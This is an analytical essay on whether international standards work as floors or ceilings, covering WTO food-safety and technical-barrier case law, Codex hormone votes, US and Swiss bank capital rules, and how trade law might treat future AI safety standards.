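Legal scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this body of law. Fontanelli (2011), in *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law*, argues that the WTO has turned international standards, which were meant as minimum levels of safety and quality, into ceilings. In trade disputes, the standards serve as an agreed measure of how little a rule needs to restrict trade, so only a country whose rules are stricter than the standard has much reason to fear a challenge.

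Victor (2000), in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, thought that the agreement leaves countries "wide latitude" to depart from international standards if they meet the treaty's conditions. He found no sign of the downward harmonisation that consumer groups had feared. The standards had had "remarkably little impact" on national levels of protection, except in countries without elaborate rules of their own, mostly developing ones, where they tended to raise the level. Governments had begun to share a procedure, risk assessment, and Victor expected that more use of it might make their rules more diverse.

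Much of the case law supports him. The Appellate Body refused to make Codex standards binding, called stricter protection a right, required no minimum level of risk and let governments rely on minority scientific opinion. The 2008 ruling, which came after he wrote, went further toward his view by telling panels not to apply their own scientific preferences. But he also considered the system for giving panels expert advice highly effective, and eight years later the Appellate Body found that the choice of experts had compromised a panel.

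The best evidence for Fontanelli's view is that Article 3.3 always leads back to Article 5.1. Every country that goes above the standard must therefore have a risk assessment, while countries that conform can rely on the one behind the standard. A European ban lost even though it was sincere, which also supports his view. He goes too far in suggesting that a state wishing to exceed a standard must prove it inadequate, because the challenger must first make a case against the stricter rule, as he notes elsewhere in his article.

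The importing country lost all three disputes available to Victor, which concerned beef in Europe, salmon in Australia and tests on fruit and nuts in Japan. Japan lost again over apples. These losses may make WTO rulings look less favorable to strict countries than they are, because exporters choose which cases to bring and have no reason to spend years on one they expect to lose. The cases that reach a ruling will therefore include many of the weakest rules. Defending countries can also win, as South Korea did in April 2019, when the Appellate Body overturned a ruling against its restrictions on Japanese seafood after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The panel had concentrated on Korea's numerical limit for radiation and neglected the rest of its stated goal, which included keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

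International standards may also have their main effect outside rulings, when governments loosen their rules to avoid a dispute. Fontanelli cites an allegation, repeated by several scholars, that Japan loosened pesticide limits that were stricter than those of Codex because it wanted to avoid a case by New Zealand or the United States. If the allegation is true, the Codex standard worked as a ceiling without a ruling. Governments rarely announce such motives, so it would be hard to tell how often this happens.

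Victor is closer to the truth about current law. A country whose scientists can give a reasoned account of a danger may set a limit well below that of Codex, and after 2008 a panel should not reject that limit on the grounds that other scientists are less concerned. Fontanelli is right that all the pressure falls on countries whose rules are stricter than the standard, since they must produce a competent risk assessment. The EU could afford three scientific opinions and a decade of legal fees, but many governments could not, and for them the same legal test makes the international standard much closer to a real ceiling.

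### Enforcement without a working Appellate Body

Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case because the United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges were exceeding the powers governments had given them. Panels still issue reports, but WTO members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending. Without adoption, the ruling is not binding and sanctions cannot be authorised. A losing government can therefore stop a case indefinitely by appealing, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void".

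Two disputes involving Costa Rica show the difference this makes. In April 2022 a panel found that Costa Rica had restricted imports of Mexican avocados without an adequate risk assessment. Both countries belonged to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators. Costa Rica did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the report the following month. In December 2024 Costa Rica won a case against Panama, which had kept out its dairy products, meat and fruit. Panama had not joined the arrangement. In January 2025 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear appeals, so the ruling did not become binding.

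Whether the SPS tests can be enforced now depends on which countries are in the dispute. The EU, Canada, Japan and China take part in the interim arrangement, but the United States does not. A new dispute over hormones between Canada and the EU could therefore still end in a binding decision, while the losing side could block such a decision in a dispute between the United States and the EU.

The conditional ceiling on stricter national rules has weakened since the WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning, because a government that fails the evidence test can often keep its rule without facing authorised sanctions. But exporting countries with enough economic power can retaliate without authorisation. A 2021 EU regulation, for instance, allows the Union to take countermeasures against a country that appeals a ruling to the defunct body and refuses arbitration. A small country with sound science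 and a powerful trading partner was probably better off when judges could issue a binding ruling in its favour.

Strict countries have also lost the WTO's Appellate Body, which often took their side against panels. Appeals freed the EU from the duty to conform to Codex in 1998 and from the "critical mass" test in 2008, and let South Korea keep its seafood restrictions in 2019. If a panel made the same mistakes today and the parties had not agreed to arbitration, the country could block the report but could not get the mistakes corrected.

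## What floors and ceilings do to strictness in practice

The main practical doubt about floors is that a government with the legal right to exceed a standard may still fail to get a stricter rule past its own banks or legislature. Once a common minimum exists, an industry can call anything above it gold-plating, and the minimum may become the most that any government dares to ask. Ceilings raise a doubt about the negotiations. Governments may fight harder over a standard if they know it will limit their own rules, and this could change what they agree on.

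### American leverage rules

The Basel leverage ratio requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 3% of everything it has lent, invested or promised, however safe. In 2014 US regulators set higher figures for the country's eight most important banking groups: 5% for the parent company and 6% for the insured banks it owned. The Basel Committee has since raised its own standard part of the way towards those figures by adding a buffer for the world's most important banks, equal to half the surcharge each already faces in its risk-weighted requirement.

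For a banking group with exposures of $1 trillion and a surcharge of 2%, the original Basel minimum is $30 billion of capital, and the current one is $40 billion. The American rule of 2014 required $50 billion.

In November 2025 the US regulators replaced their fixed addition with the Basel formula, which lowers the capital required of the group in this example from $50 billion to $40 billion. In the speech *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision says the change restores the ratio to its role as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules (Bowman, 2026). Under a flat ratio, a government bond needs as much capital as a risky loan of the same size. A bank constrained by the ratio therefore has a reason to hold fewer bonds.

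Michael Barr, who held Bowman's job until early 2025 and stayed on as a governor, objected that the change would cut the capital required in the insured banks by about $210 billion, making them more likely to fail and exposing the deposit insurance fund to the losses. The regulators estimated that the capital required of the parent companies would fall by less than 2%, because other rules still keep most of the $210 billion inside the group.

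### From a large increase to a small cut

US plans for the last part of Basel III changed even more. The July 2023 proposal would have raised common equity requirements by about 19% for the largest banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* puts the average increase for all affected banking groups at 16%, and the increase for the most important groups under a scaled-back 2024 version at 9%. According to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), the regulators withdrew the 2023 plan in March 2026 and issued three new proposals. Bowman expected the new Basel III rules to raise requirements for the largest banks slightly, and a lower surcharge to reduce them by slightly more.

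Much of the gold-plating in the 2023 plan applied to ordinary lending. Regulators added 20 percentage points to the Basel risk weights for mortgages, partly to keep the biggest banks from gaining an advantage over smaller ones still under older rules. Suppose a family borrows $400,000 to buy a house and Basel gives the loan a weight of 30%. With a common equity requirement of 7%, the bank needs $8,400 of capital. The extra 20 points raise the weight to 50% and the capital to $14,000. Banks campaigned against the plan on television and in Washington, and the 2026 version omits the addition.

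Bowman argues that the extra requirements do more harm than good. In her view, requiring too much capital for low-risk lending makes credit scarcer and pushes mortgages and business loans towards less regulated lenders. She also argues that part of the American excess was unintended. The Federal Reserve introduced the surcharge for the most important banks in 2015 and promised to review its formula regularly, but more than ten years later it had not completed a review. Surcharges therefore rose even when banks grew only in line with the economy, and they diverged from the international method. The proposal realigns the surcharge with that method and links it to economic growth.

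So far this looks like a floor turning into a political ceiling, with regulators lowering their requirements to the international figure and citing its existence as one reason. But Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, says a departure from Basel should be judged by whether it is reasonable and matches capital to risk, regardless of the international standard. The package is stricter than Basel in some places and looser in others.

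The largest American departure from Basel, dropping banks' internal models, makes US rules stricter. Basel lets banks use these models, with their supervisor's approval, to estimate the riskiness of their loans. A model can produce a much lower figure than the standard weights do, so the Basel Committee limits the reduction. Once the limit is fully phased in, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives $1 trillion and a foreign bank's models give $700 billion, the bank must count $725 billion and, at 7%, needs $50.75 billion of common equity. An American bank without access to models needs $70 billion for the same assets. Bowman confirms that dropping the models leaves US banks with higher capital charges than their international peers.

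Other departures from Basel loosen the rules. For operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, Basel counts the larger of a bank's fee income and fee expenses. For activities such as credit cards, the US proposal would count only the difference between the two. A card business that takes in $10 billion of fees and pays out $8 billion would count $2 billion instead of $10 billion. At 15%, one of the rates in the Basel formula, its charge would drop from $1.5 billion to $300 million. The proposal also gives banks more credit than Basel does for diversified trading positions.

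Under the peer-review rules, the stricter treatment of loans cannot make up for a looser treatment of fees. Bowman has answered critics of these departures by warning that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part in it at all. Because the Committee relies on its members' commitments, it can do little to counter such a threat from its largest financial centre.

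The leverage change is final, and so are changes to the annual stress test, which sets a further buffer based on how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted these changes on 30 September. The vote was 6 to 1, and the reforms include averaging the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Basel III rules are still proposals. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

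The Basel text for this last part of the package has not changed since 2017, yet American regulators planned to raise requirements by 16% and, less than three years later, planned to trim them. New officials and a determined industry explain that reversal better than the standard does. But the standard does seem to have limited how far the regulators retreated. On leverage, they stopped exactly at the Basel formula for parent companies, and on the surcharge they cited the international method as the benchmark. Opponents of stricter rules could use Basel as a target, but it may also have kept them from asking for less. Without a common minimum, American leverage requirements might have fallen further.

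### Switzerland and the capital of UBS

While American regulators were moving towards the Basel standard, the Swiss government was trying to move further above it. In March 2023 Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, came close to collapse, and the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over with state support. UBS is now the only Swiss bank of its size, and its failure would be very hard for a small country to absorb. Hernández de Cos's advice to exceed the minimum where banks carry additional risks fits this case.

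The Swiss government blames part of the Credit Suisse crisis on how the parent bank financed its foreign subsidiaries. The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), published in April, proposes that a parent bank back the full book value of its foreign subsidiaries with common equity. At present, a parent bank can finance around half of that value with debt.

Suppose a parent bank owns a foreign subsidiary worth $100 billion and backs 45% of it with common equity, which is roughly UBS's position today. If the subsidiary loses $10 billion in value, the parent loses $10 billion of equity. Its requirement falls too, because it now has a smaller subsidiary to back, but only by $4.5 billion. The remaining $5.5 billion has to come out of the capital that protects the rest of the bank. In general,

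shortfall = (1 − f) × loss

where f is the share of the subsidiary's value that common equity backs.

| Share backed by common equity | Shortfall after a $10 billion loss | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $5.5 billion | UBS today, approximately |
| 80% | $2 billion | Government considered and rejected it |
| 90% | $1 billion | Upper house of parliament backed it |
| 100% | None | Government's proposal |

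The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Questions and answers* (2026) uses this reasoning to reject a partial increase. Credit Suisse could not sell foreign businesses in an emergency without damaging the parent's capital ratio, and any share below 100% leaves some of that problem unsolved. The government also rejected two more drastic ideas, setting a general leverage ratio of 15% and separating UBS's American business.

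UBS's objections rely heavily on comparisons with other countries. The bank told the government that it would face requirements at least 50% higher than its competitors', according to Wealth and Society's *UBS backs financial stability but flags risks of proposed capital rules*. It also contrasted the plan with deregulation in Europe and the United States (FX News Group's *UBS responds to Federal Council's consultation on amendment to the Banking Act*). The Swiss Bankers Association went further, saying that the tightening "contradicts both the Basel Standards and international practice" (quoted in WealthBriefing).

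The part about Basel is legally weak, because members may go beyond the standards, so a rule that is merely stricter cannot contradict them. It is more effective as a political argument, because it makes the minimum look like the normal level and a stricter country look like the one departing from it. Critics in Switzerland call gold-plating the "Swiss finish".

The government replied that, by its calculations, UBS's common equity ratio would be 15.5% after the reform, 1.1 percentage points higher than before and within the range of its international peers. This does not directly answer UBS, which was comparing requirements, because the government compared the capital that banks actually hold. According to Swissinfo, Antoine Martin of the Swiss National Bank said the plan would put UBS among the leaders of the big global banks on risk-weighted capital, but only around their average on the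 leverage ratio.

The cost is also in dispute. The government estimates that full backing, with some smaller changes, would raise the parent bank's requirement by about $20 billion. UBS would have to find only about $9 billion of that, because it already holds more than it must. The finance department hired two experts, who disagree about what each additional $10 billion would cost. The first says $320 million a year and the second $560 million. Most of the difference comes from whether investors would accept lower returns from a safer bank. The first expert allows for this, while the second assumes that lenders already count on a state rescue and so would not reward the extra safety.

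International norms led the Swiss government to weaken parts of the package. It had wanted banks to back the value of their software fully with common equity, but after consultation it chose to make them write software off within three years, in line with EU rules. It dropped a similar measure on deferred tax assets, which are future tax savings that a bank counts as assets, for the time being. The government wrote that this measure would have improved stability but "would be an exception internationally". On a third measure, it decided to wait and see what other countries did. The government gave way where Switzerland would have stood alone for a modest gain, but it kept the full 100% requirement for foreign subsidiaries, where the country's own crisis had exposed the weakness.

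Parliament has so far stayed close to that. On 23 September 2026 the upper house, the Council of States, voted 29 to 16 for 90% backing, which had been a minority proposal (APA's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026); Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate votes for 90% CET1 capital backing for UBS* (2026) also covers the vote). In November the economic committee of the lower house, the National Council, took the same line (*Lex UBS* (2026)). The committee's vote was 13 to 12, according to Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026), which also gives UBS's estimate of the extra capital as about $16 billion. The government's own figures imply a similar rise in the requirement. Moving from 45% to 100% accounts for about $18 billion, so moving to 90% would account for nearly $15 billion, plus $2 billion for the smaller changes.

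The bankers' association responded within hours with an urgent appeal to the National Council, warning of consequences far beyond UBS. The full chamber is due to decide in December, according to finews.ch's *Bankiervereinigung* (2026). Even if it rejects the plan, the government, the central bank, the supervisor and one house of parliament will have backed a rule well above the Basel minimum. If that minimum had become a firm political ceiling, the plan would have failed much earlier.

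The Swiss and American disputes suggest that, in practice, rival financial centres' requirements limit a strict country more than the Basel text does. UBS complained about deregulation in the United States and Europe, and Bowman noted that the increase from her Basel III proposal would be similar to the one expected in Britain. If each country looks to the others, requirements above the minimum can all fall together, and the floor matters because it marks where they should stop. But two countries with very large banks are a small sample, and a recent bank failure at home may explain Swiss resolve better than the Basel rules do.

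### Who objects to a standard

The legal effect of a standard also changes who has a reason to oppose it. Suppose five countries want rules with stringency 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a committee proposes a standard of 3. If the standard is a floor, the countries at 1 and 2 object because they would have to tighten their rules, while the countries at 4 and 5 can keep theirs. If it is a conditional ceiling, the countries at 4 and 5 object because they would have to justify their rules. The countries at 1 and 2 give up nothing and may gain easier access to the strict countries' markets.

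In theory, then, negotiators should push for a weaker standard if it will serve as a floor and a stricter one if it will serve as a conditional ceiling. Strict countries facing a conditional ceiling can also block the standard's adoption. Without a Codex limit, an exporter can still demand a risk assessment, but it cannot point to an international limit that the importing country's rule exceeds in strictness.

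### The Codex votes on growth promoters

The history of Codex's hormone standards fits this account fairly well. In 1991, when governments could still decide for themselves whether to follow Codex standards, the Codex Commission voted against adopting limits for growth hormones in beef. European governments led the opposition.

The Commission voted again in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect. This time it adopted the standards by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. They would have failed if three of the countries in favour had voted against them. The ballot was secret, but the debate showed that the United States pressed for adoption and the EU and its member states resisted.

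WTO law had made Codex standards more important to both sides. In 1991, an American exporter could cite a Codex standard when arguing with European officials. In 1995, the standard could also support a legal claim that ended in trade sanctions. The United States began its WTO case against the European ban in January 1996, and losing the vote meant the EU had to defend the ban against that claim.

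A similar fight took place in July 2012 over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The Commission adopted limits by 69 votes to 67, again in a secret ballot with 7 abstentions. Supporters included the United States, Brazil and Canada, while the EU, China and Russia opposed the limits. The EU doubted the safety data, which included a study of only six human volunteers. China was concerned because its people eat more offal, which contains higher residues. The adopted limit was 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle and 90 for kidney.

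Countries reacted differently to the ractopamine vote. The EU and China kept their bans. Russia joined the WTO that August and in December began to demand proof that imported meat was free of the drug. Within weeks of the vote, Taiwan's legislature, which had been deadlocked over American beef, passed a law allowing residues in beef. Taiwan then adopted the Codex figure of 10 for muscle. The Codex vote was not the only cause, since the United States had been pressing Taiwan for years and had held up trade talks over the issue, but it gave a government that wanted to settle the dispute an international limit to cite.

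Strict countries have sometimes blocked a standard. In 1997 the Codex Alimentarius Commission voted to postpone a decision on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, and the proposal was still on hold in 2015. Veggeland and Borgen (2005) argue in *Negotiating International Food Standards* that the creation of the WTO led governments to bring their trade interests and alliances into Codex, which had been a more technical forum.

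These votes are better evidence of whether Codex adopts a standard than of how strict the standard is. The Commission mostly accepts, rejects or postpones the residue limits its scientific advisers recommend. Delegates in 1995 did not weaken a strict limit through bargaining. The new legal effect seems to have given exporters a reason to force a vote and opponents a reason to resist, without changing the limits they voted on.

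### How Basel members settle disagreements

The Basel Committee decides by consensus, and any member may adopt stricter rules than the agreed standard. As expected from the example of the five countries, the strongest resistance has come from members that wanted a weaker standard. The main dispute in the final stage of Basel III was over the limit on internal models. American negotiators wanted a higher percentage, which would have let banks benefit less from their models. France and Germany, whose banks relied on models much more, wanted a lower one. The argument delayed the agreement for most of 2017, until members settled on 72.5%.

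The Americans could accept that figure and still adopt stricter rules at home. Their 2026 proposal removes internal models for credit risk altogether, and they need not justify this to the Committee. The EU, by contrast, lost the 1995 Codex vote on hormones and then faced litigation and sanctions for keeping its ban. Strict countries therefore have much less to lose from a weak compromise in Basel than in Codex, which may make strict members of the Basel Committee too willing to accept a low common standard.

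The legal effect of the standards is probably not the only reason for the difference. The Codex Commission has about four times as many members as the Basel Committee, with exporters and importers on opposite sides, so it would probably have more trouble reaching consensus whatever WTO law required. There is no known case of governments negotiating the same standard once as a floor and once as a ceiling, which would help isolate the legal effect.

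The hormone votes of 1991 and 1995 come closest to a controlled comparison, because the Commission considered much the same proposals before and after the law changed. But different delegations attended, and by 1991 governments were already negotiating the SPS Agreement, so some may have voted with its likely effect in mind. Floors can also provoke close and bitter fights. A determined group of countries blocked the IMO's attempts to adopt a carbon price, which would have been a floor for flag states.

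### How closely countries follow Codex limits

If Codex worked as a ceiling in practice, few countries would have stricter limits than it does, and those that did would be loosening them. If it worked as a floor, few would have looser limits. Codex cannot tell which is closer to the truth. It used to ask governments to declare formally which standards they accepted, but few did, and it abolished the procedure in 2005. Researchers have therefore had to compare national limits with Codex limits one at a time.

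Li and Beghin (2014), in *Protectionism indices for non-tariff measures*, devised a score for doing this across many countries, pesticides and veterinary drugs. For a national limit L and a Codex limit C, the score is

score = exp((C − L) ÷ C)

A national limit that matches the Codex limit scores 1. A stricter limit scores more, up to about 2.72 for a country that allows no residue, and a looser limit scores less. If the Codex limit is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, a national limit of 0.1 scores 2.23 and one of 1.0 scores 0.37. Averaging these scores gives a figure for each product or country.

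Li and Beghin found that national limits varied widely, with some stricter than Codex and others looser. GAO had found differences in both directions when it compared American and Codex pesticide limits in 1991, before the SPS Agreement. If Codex standards were a strict ceiling or a strict floor on protection, so many national limits would not fall on both sides of them. This agrees with Victor's view that the standards had little effect on countries with elaborate rules of their own.

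The scores don't distinguish strictness a country chose from strictness produced by a default rule. Many countries have never set a limit for a given pesticide on a given crop. Some apply the Codex limit in that case, but the EU generally allows only 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, which would score 2.66 against a Codex limit of 0.5, almost as high as a complete ban. A country can therefore look very strict because its regulators decided that a pesticide was dangerous, or because no manufacturer ever asked them for a limit. An exporter loses the sale in both cases, but only in the first has the country looked at the evidence and chosen more protection than Codex.

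## Whether trade law would turn an AI standard into a ceiling

Codex limits are a conditional ceiling because the SPS Agreement refers to them, but that agreement would not have the same effect on an AI standard. It covers listed risks to people, animals and plants, mainly from pests, diseases and harmful substances in food. The risk that a chatbot helps someone make a weapon is not on the list, even if the weapon is biological. The agreement might apply if a government required importers to screen meat with AI software, but only because the requirement concerned meat.

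An exporting country that objected to strict AI rules would have to rely mainly on the TBT Agreement, which covers most other product rules. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021) reports that governments were already using it to notify each other of rules on drones, self-driving vehicles and internet-connected devices. The TBT Agreement also gives international standards legal weight, but its test for departing from them differs from the SPS test.

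### The TBT test

Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation (a mandatory rule on products) must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* lists national security, health, safety, the environment and the prevention of deceptive practices as examples, but other objectives can also qualify. Whether a rule is necessary depends partly on what could happen if the country did not achieve its objective.

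Article 2.4 requires members to use a relevant international standard "as a basis for" their technical regulations if one exists or is nearly complete, unless it would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for their objective. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows such a standard and pursues one of the listed objectives is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a challenger can rebut the presumption.

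The preamble recognises that a country may protect health and safety "at the levels it considers appropriate". The WTO secretariat's explanation, reprinted in *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017), gives the example of stricter building rules in places prone to earthquakes. The agreement also favours rules about performance over rules about design. For instance, a government should require a fire door to resist fire for 30 minutes rather than to be made of steel an inch thick. For AI, this would favour a limit on how often a model gives dangerous answers over a rule on how its developer must train it.

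| | SPS Agreement | TBT Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes covered | Listed food, animal and plant risks | Any legitimate objective |
| Standards that count | Mainly those of Codex and two other named bodies | Those of any body that meets a general test |
| What a stricter country needs | A risk assessment that supports its rule | An objective that the standard would not properly fulfil |
| Who must make the first case | The challenger | The challenger |

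The TBT Agreement does not require a formal risk assessment, which matters for AI because some of the harms governments worry about have never happened. A country could defend a rule with test results, expert judgement and information about how people use a model. But Downes, who compares the TBT Agreement with the SPS Agreement, disputes the common view that the TBT Agreement always leaves regulators more freedom. The SPS Agreement requires more evidence, but in some respects it gives a country a safer basis for defending its choices, including its level of protection.

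Article 2.4 would not make an AI standard a floor. It applies "where technical regulations are required", so a country with no AI rules would not breach it. Weak AI rules would attract few complaints from abroad, for the same reason that weak food rules attract few.

### Sardines and the meaning of "basis"

In 2002 the WTO Appellate Body applied Article 2.4 to a European regulation on tinned fish. The EU let sellers use the name "sardines" only for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found in European waters. Peru exported a related species, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard allowed that species and others to carry the name if the label added a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines".

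The EU argued that it had used the standard as a basis because its regulation had a "rational relationship" with the standard and adopted the part reserving the plain name for *Sardina pilchardus*. The judges required a much closer connection. They held that a country must take account of every part of a standard that bears on its rule, and that a rule cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. The EU prohibited a name that Codex permitted, so it had not used the standard as a basis.

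The panel had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body shifted the burden of proof to Peru, following its approach in the hormones dispute. Peru had to show that the standard could achieve the EU's three aims (market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition) and was suitable for doing so.

Peru still won because the EU had assumed that European consumers used "sardines" only for *Sardina pilchardus*, and the evidence did not establish this for most member states. A country that departs from a standard can therefore lose if its objective depends on a poorly supported factual claim.

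Peru had objected that a complainant cannot easily prove anything about another government's objectives. The judges replied that a complainant could ask for an explanation under Article 2.5, and that they had to assume the other government would answer in good faith. Their reply may be optimistic for AI. A government that restricts a model because of what its intelligence agency found in secret tests is unlikely to share the results, and without them a challenger would struggle to show that a public standard dealt with the same danger.

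The judges also decided that a standard can count even if the body that adopted it did not reach consensus. An AI standard passed by a narrow vote might therefore acquire legal weight against the countries that opposed it, as Codex's hormone standards did.

### Tuna and the bodies that count

The TBT Agreement does not name any standard-setters, so someone has to decide whether a body counts as international. The WTO Appellate Body did this in 2012 in a dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna. Mexico wanted the United States to follow the definition of "dolphin-safe" in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, which both countries had joined.

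The judges held that an international standard must come from a body with recognised activities in standardisation, whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The body must be open at every stage of a standard's development and must not put some countries at a disadvantage in joining. The dolphin programme failed this test because new members needed an invitation, which existing members had to agree on by consensus. An invitation would have been acceptable only if it followed automatically from a request to join.

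The other requirement is easier to meet. A body can qualify after producing a single standard, and standardisation need not be its main job. Evidence of recognition includes participation by many countries and following the principles that WTO members adopted in 2000 for making international standards, which include transparency, impartiality and attention to developing countries. The TBT Agreement does not list the bodies that qualify, and the judges inferred from this that it was also meant to encourage standards from new bodies, so a new AI body could qualify.

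Mexico's claim had also failed before the panel, for a different reason. The panel had accepted the dolphin standard as international but found that Mexico had not shown the standard would fulfil American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. This is the most useful finding for a country that wants stricter AI rules, because the panel compared the standard with the country's own goal. But the Appellate Body found that the dolphin programme was not an international body, so it never decided whether the panel's approach was right.

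### ISO, the United Nations or a club

A qualifying AI standard would most likely come from joint work by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which national standards bodies from around the world can join. Their AI subcommittee, formed in 2017, had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 36 more, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had published more than 100.

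A new UN body for AI safety would probably qualify too, if any country could join and take part in the drafting. Taken literally, the openness test might exclude even the UN, because Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to the UN. But Taiwan is not a member of Codex either, and the judges in the sardines case accepted a Codex standard as international.

A club of a few governments would probably fail the requirement in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) that an international body be open to all WTO members. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles have 47 adherents, admits new members only when existing ones agree. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is similarly restricted. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with 11 other states, and any other country can join only by invitation, which requires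 the parties' unanimous consent. The treaty also binds its parties, whereas the TBT Agreement defines standards as voluntary.

A club's standard could still gain trade-law status later if ISO adopted the text after an open process. Exporters could then rely on the ISO version.

### A stricter pass mark

Suppose an open international body publishes a safety test for AI models. Testers make 10,000 dangerous requests, and a model passes if it helps with no more than 10. One country uses the same test but allows only 1. A foreign model that helps with 5 would pass the international test but fail the national one.

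If people in that country make 2 million such requests a year, a model at the international limit would give 2,000 dangerous answers, and a model at the national limit would give 200. The country says its objective is to keep the number at 200 or below.

To win under Article 2.4, the exporting country would have to show that the national rule is a technical regulation, that the test is a relevant international standard, and that the regulating country did not use the standard as a basis for the rule. Copying the test helps the regulating country, but the sardines ruling could count against it, because its rule contradicts the standard by prohibiting a model that the standard would accept. There would be no such contradiction if the standard described its pass mark as a minimum.

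The exporting country would also have to prove that a limit of 10 is effective and appropriate for the stated objective. That would be very hard if a panel accepted the figure of 200, since the standard allows ten times as many dangerous answers. It would be easier if the importing country had said only that it wanted to "protect the public", because the standard also does that to some extent.

Article 2.2 might then pose the greater threat. The exporter could propose that developers keep the limit of 10 but monitor their users and block suspicious accounts. If monitoring stopped 90% of the dangerous answers, it would cut them from 2,000 to 200 and keep the foreign model on the market. The country would need to explain why this would not work as well, perhaps because people can run a downloaded model without being monitored.

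The country would not have to show that its own rule worked perfectly. In the tuna case, the American labels only partly achieved their aims, and the Appellate Body held that the test was how much the labels contributed to those aims. It also reversed the panel's finding that the labels restricted trade more than necessary.

### When AI is a product

All of this assumes that the rule concerns a product. The ISO and IEC definitions that the TBT Agreement draws on also cover services, but the agreement expressly deals only with products and their production methods.

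AI reaches foreign customers in several forms. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026), a discussion paper for a parliamentary conference on the WTO, describes it as affecting goods, services and data flows. A car with an AI braking system is clearly a product. A company that pays for each answer from a model hosted in another country looks much more like a customer buying a service. A downloaded model is somewhere between the two, and WTO members have long disagreed about how to classify things that cross borders only as data.

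How a developer delivers a model could therefore affect which treaty applies. A single national law may also cover all these forms, and a challenger can then invoke the rules on goods for some of the law's effects and the rules on services for others.

Another difficulty is that the TBT Agreement's drafters had physical goods with fixed characteristics in mind, as Ko, an official at South Korea's trade ministry, points out in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고, 2026), an article on the agreement and the AI Act. An inspector who tests a high-voltage component can expect the next one to behave the same way, but a machine-learning system may pass a test and then behave differently as it changes over time. Even its designers may not fully understand how it reaches its decisions.

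Article 5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers conformity assessment, the testing and certification that show whether a product meets the rules. These procedures may be no stricter than a country needs to have adequate confidence in the result. They may be stricter when a faulty product would be more dangerous, so a country could justify closer checks on a medical device than on a toy. Article 5.4 also requires a country to base its procedures on any relevant international guidance, unless this is inappropriate. An international standard on how to test AI could therefore constrain a country's testing even if the standard set no pass mark.

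### When a duty on a developer concerns a product

Many proposed AI safety rules apply to companies and set few requirements for the models themselves. Under WTO case law, a rule is a technical regulation only if it is mandatory, applies to an identifiable product, and lays down that product's characteristics or related production methods. A duty to publish a safety framework, which explains how a developer will manage serious risks, is mandatory but does not obviously set requirements for a product.

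WTO rulings have reached different conclusions about which rules regulate a product's characteristics. In 2014 the Appellate Body held that the EU's ban on seal products, which had exceptions depending on who hunted the seals and why, did not lay down product characteristics. It said that a production method counts only if it is sufficiently connected to a product's characteristics. In 2024, however, in a case Malaysia brought over palm oil, a panel decided that European rules on which biofuels qualified as renewable did regulate a product characteristic. By similar reasoning, being "high-risk" might be a characteristic of an AI system.

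On these rulings, typical AI duties might divide as follows:

| Duty | Probable position under the TBT Agreement |
|---|---|
| A robot must stop when someone steps in front of it | Technical regulation |
| A model must refuse to help make weapons | Technical regulation, if the model is a product |
| A laboratory must test a model against set requirements before sale | Conformity assessment, if the model is a product |
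| A developer must check its training data for bias | Arguable, depending on the effect on the finished system |
| A developer must publish its safety framework | Probably outside |
| A developer must report serious incidents to the government | Probably outside |

Ko would apply the agreement more broadly, arguing that the duties on risk management, data quality and technical documents in the EU's AI Act fit the definition of a technical regulation. The Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. The EU itself notified the draft to the WTO as a technical regulation in November 2021. But the duties Ko cites are among the conditions an AI system must meet before sale. The argument would be harder to make for a separate law that only required a company to publish its policies.

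### The weaker pull of standards in services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has no close equivalent to Article 2.4. Its Article VI covers licensing requirements, qualifications and technical standards in sectors that a country has promised to open to foreign suppliers. Until members agree on fuller rules, a country must not apply them in a way that undermines its promise, is more burdensome than necessary and could not reasonably have been expected when it made the promise.

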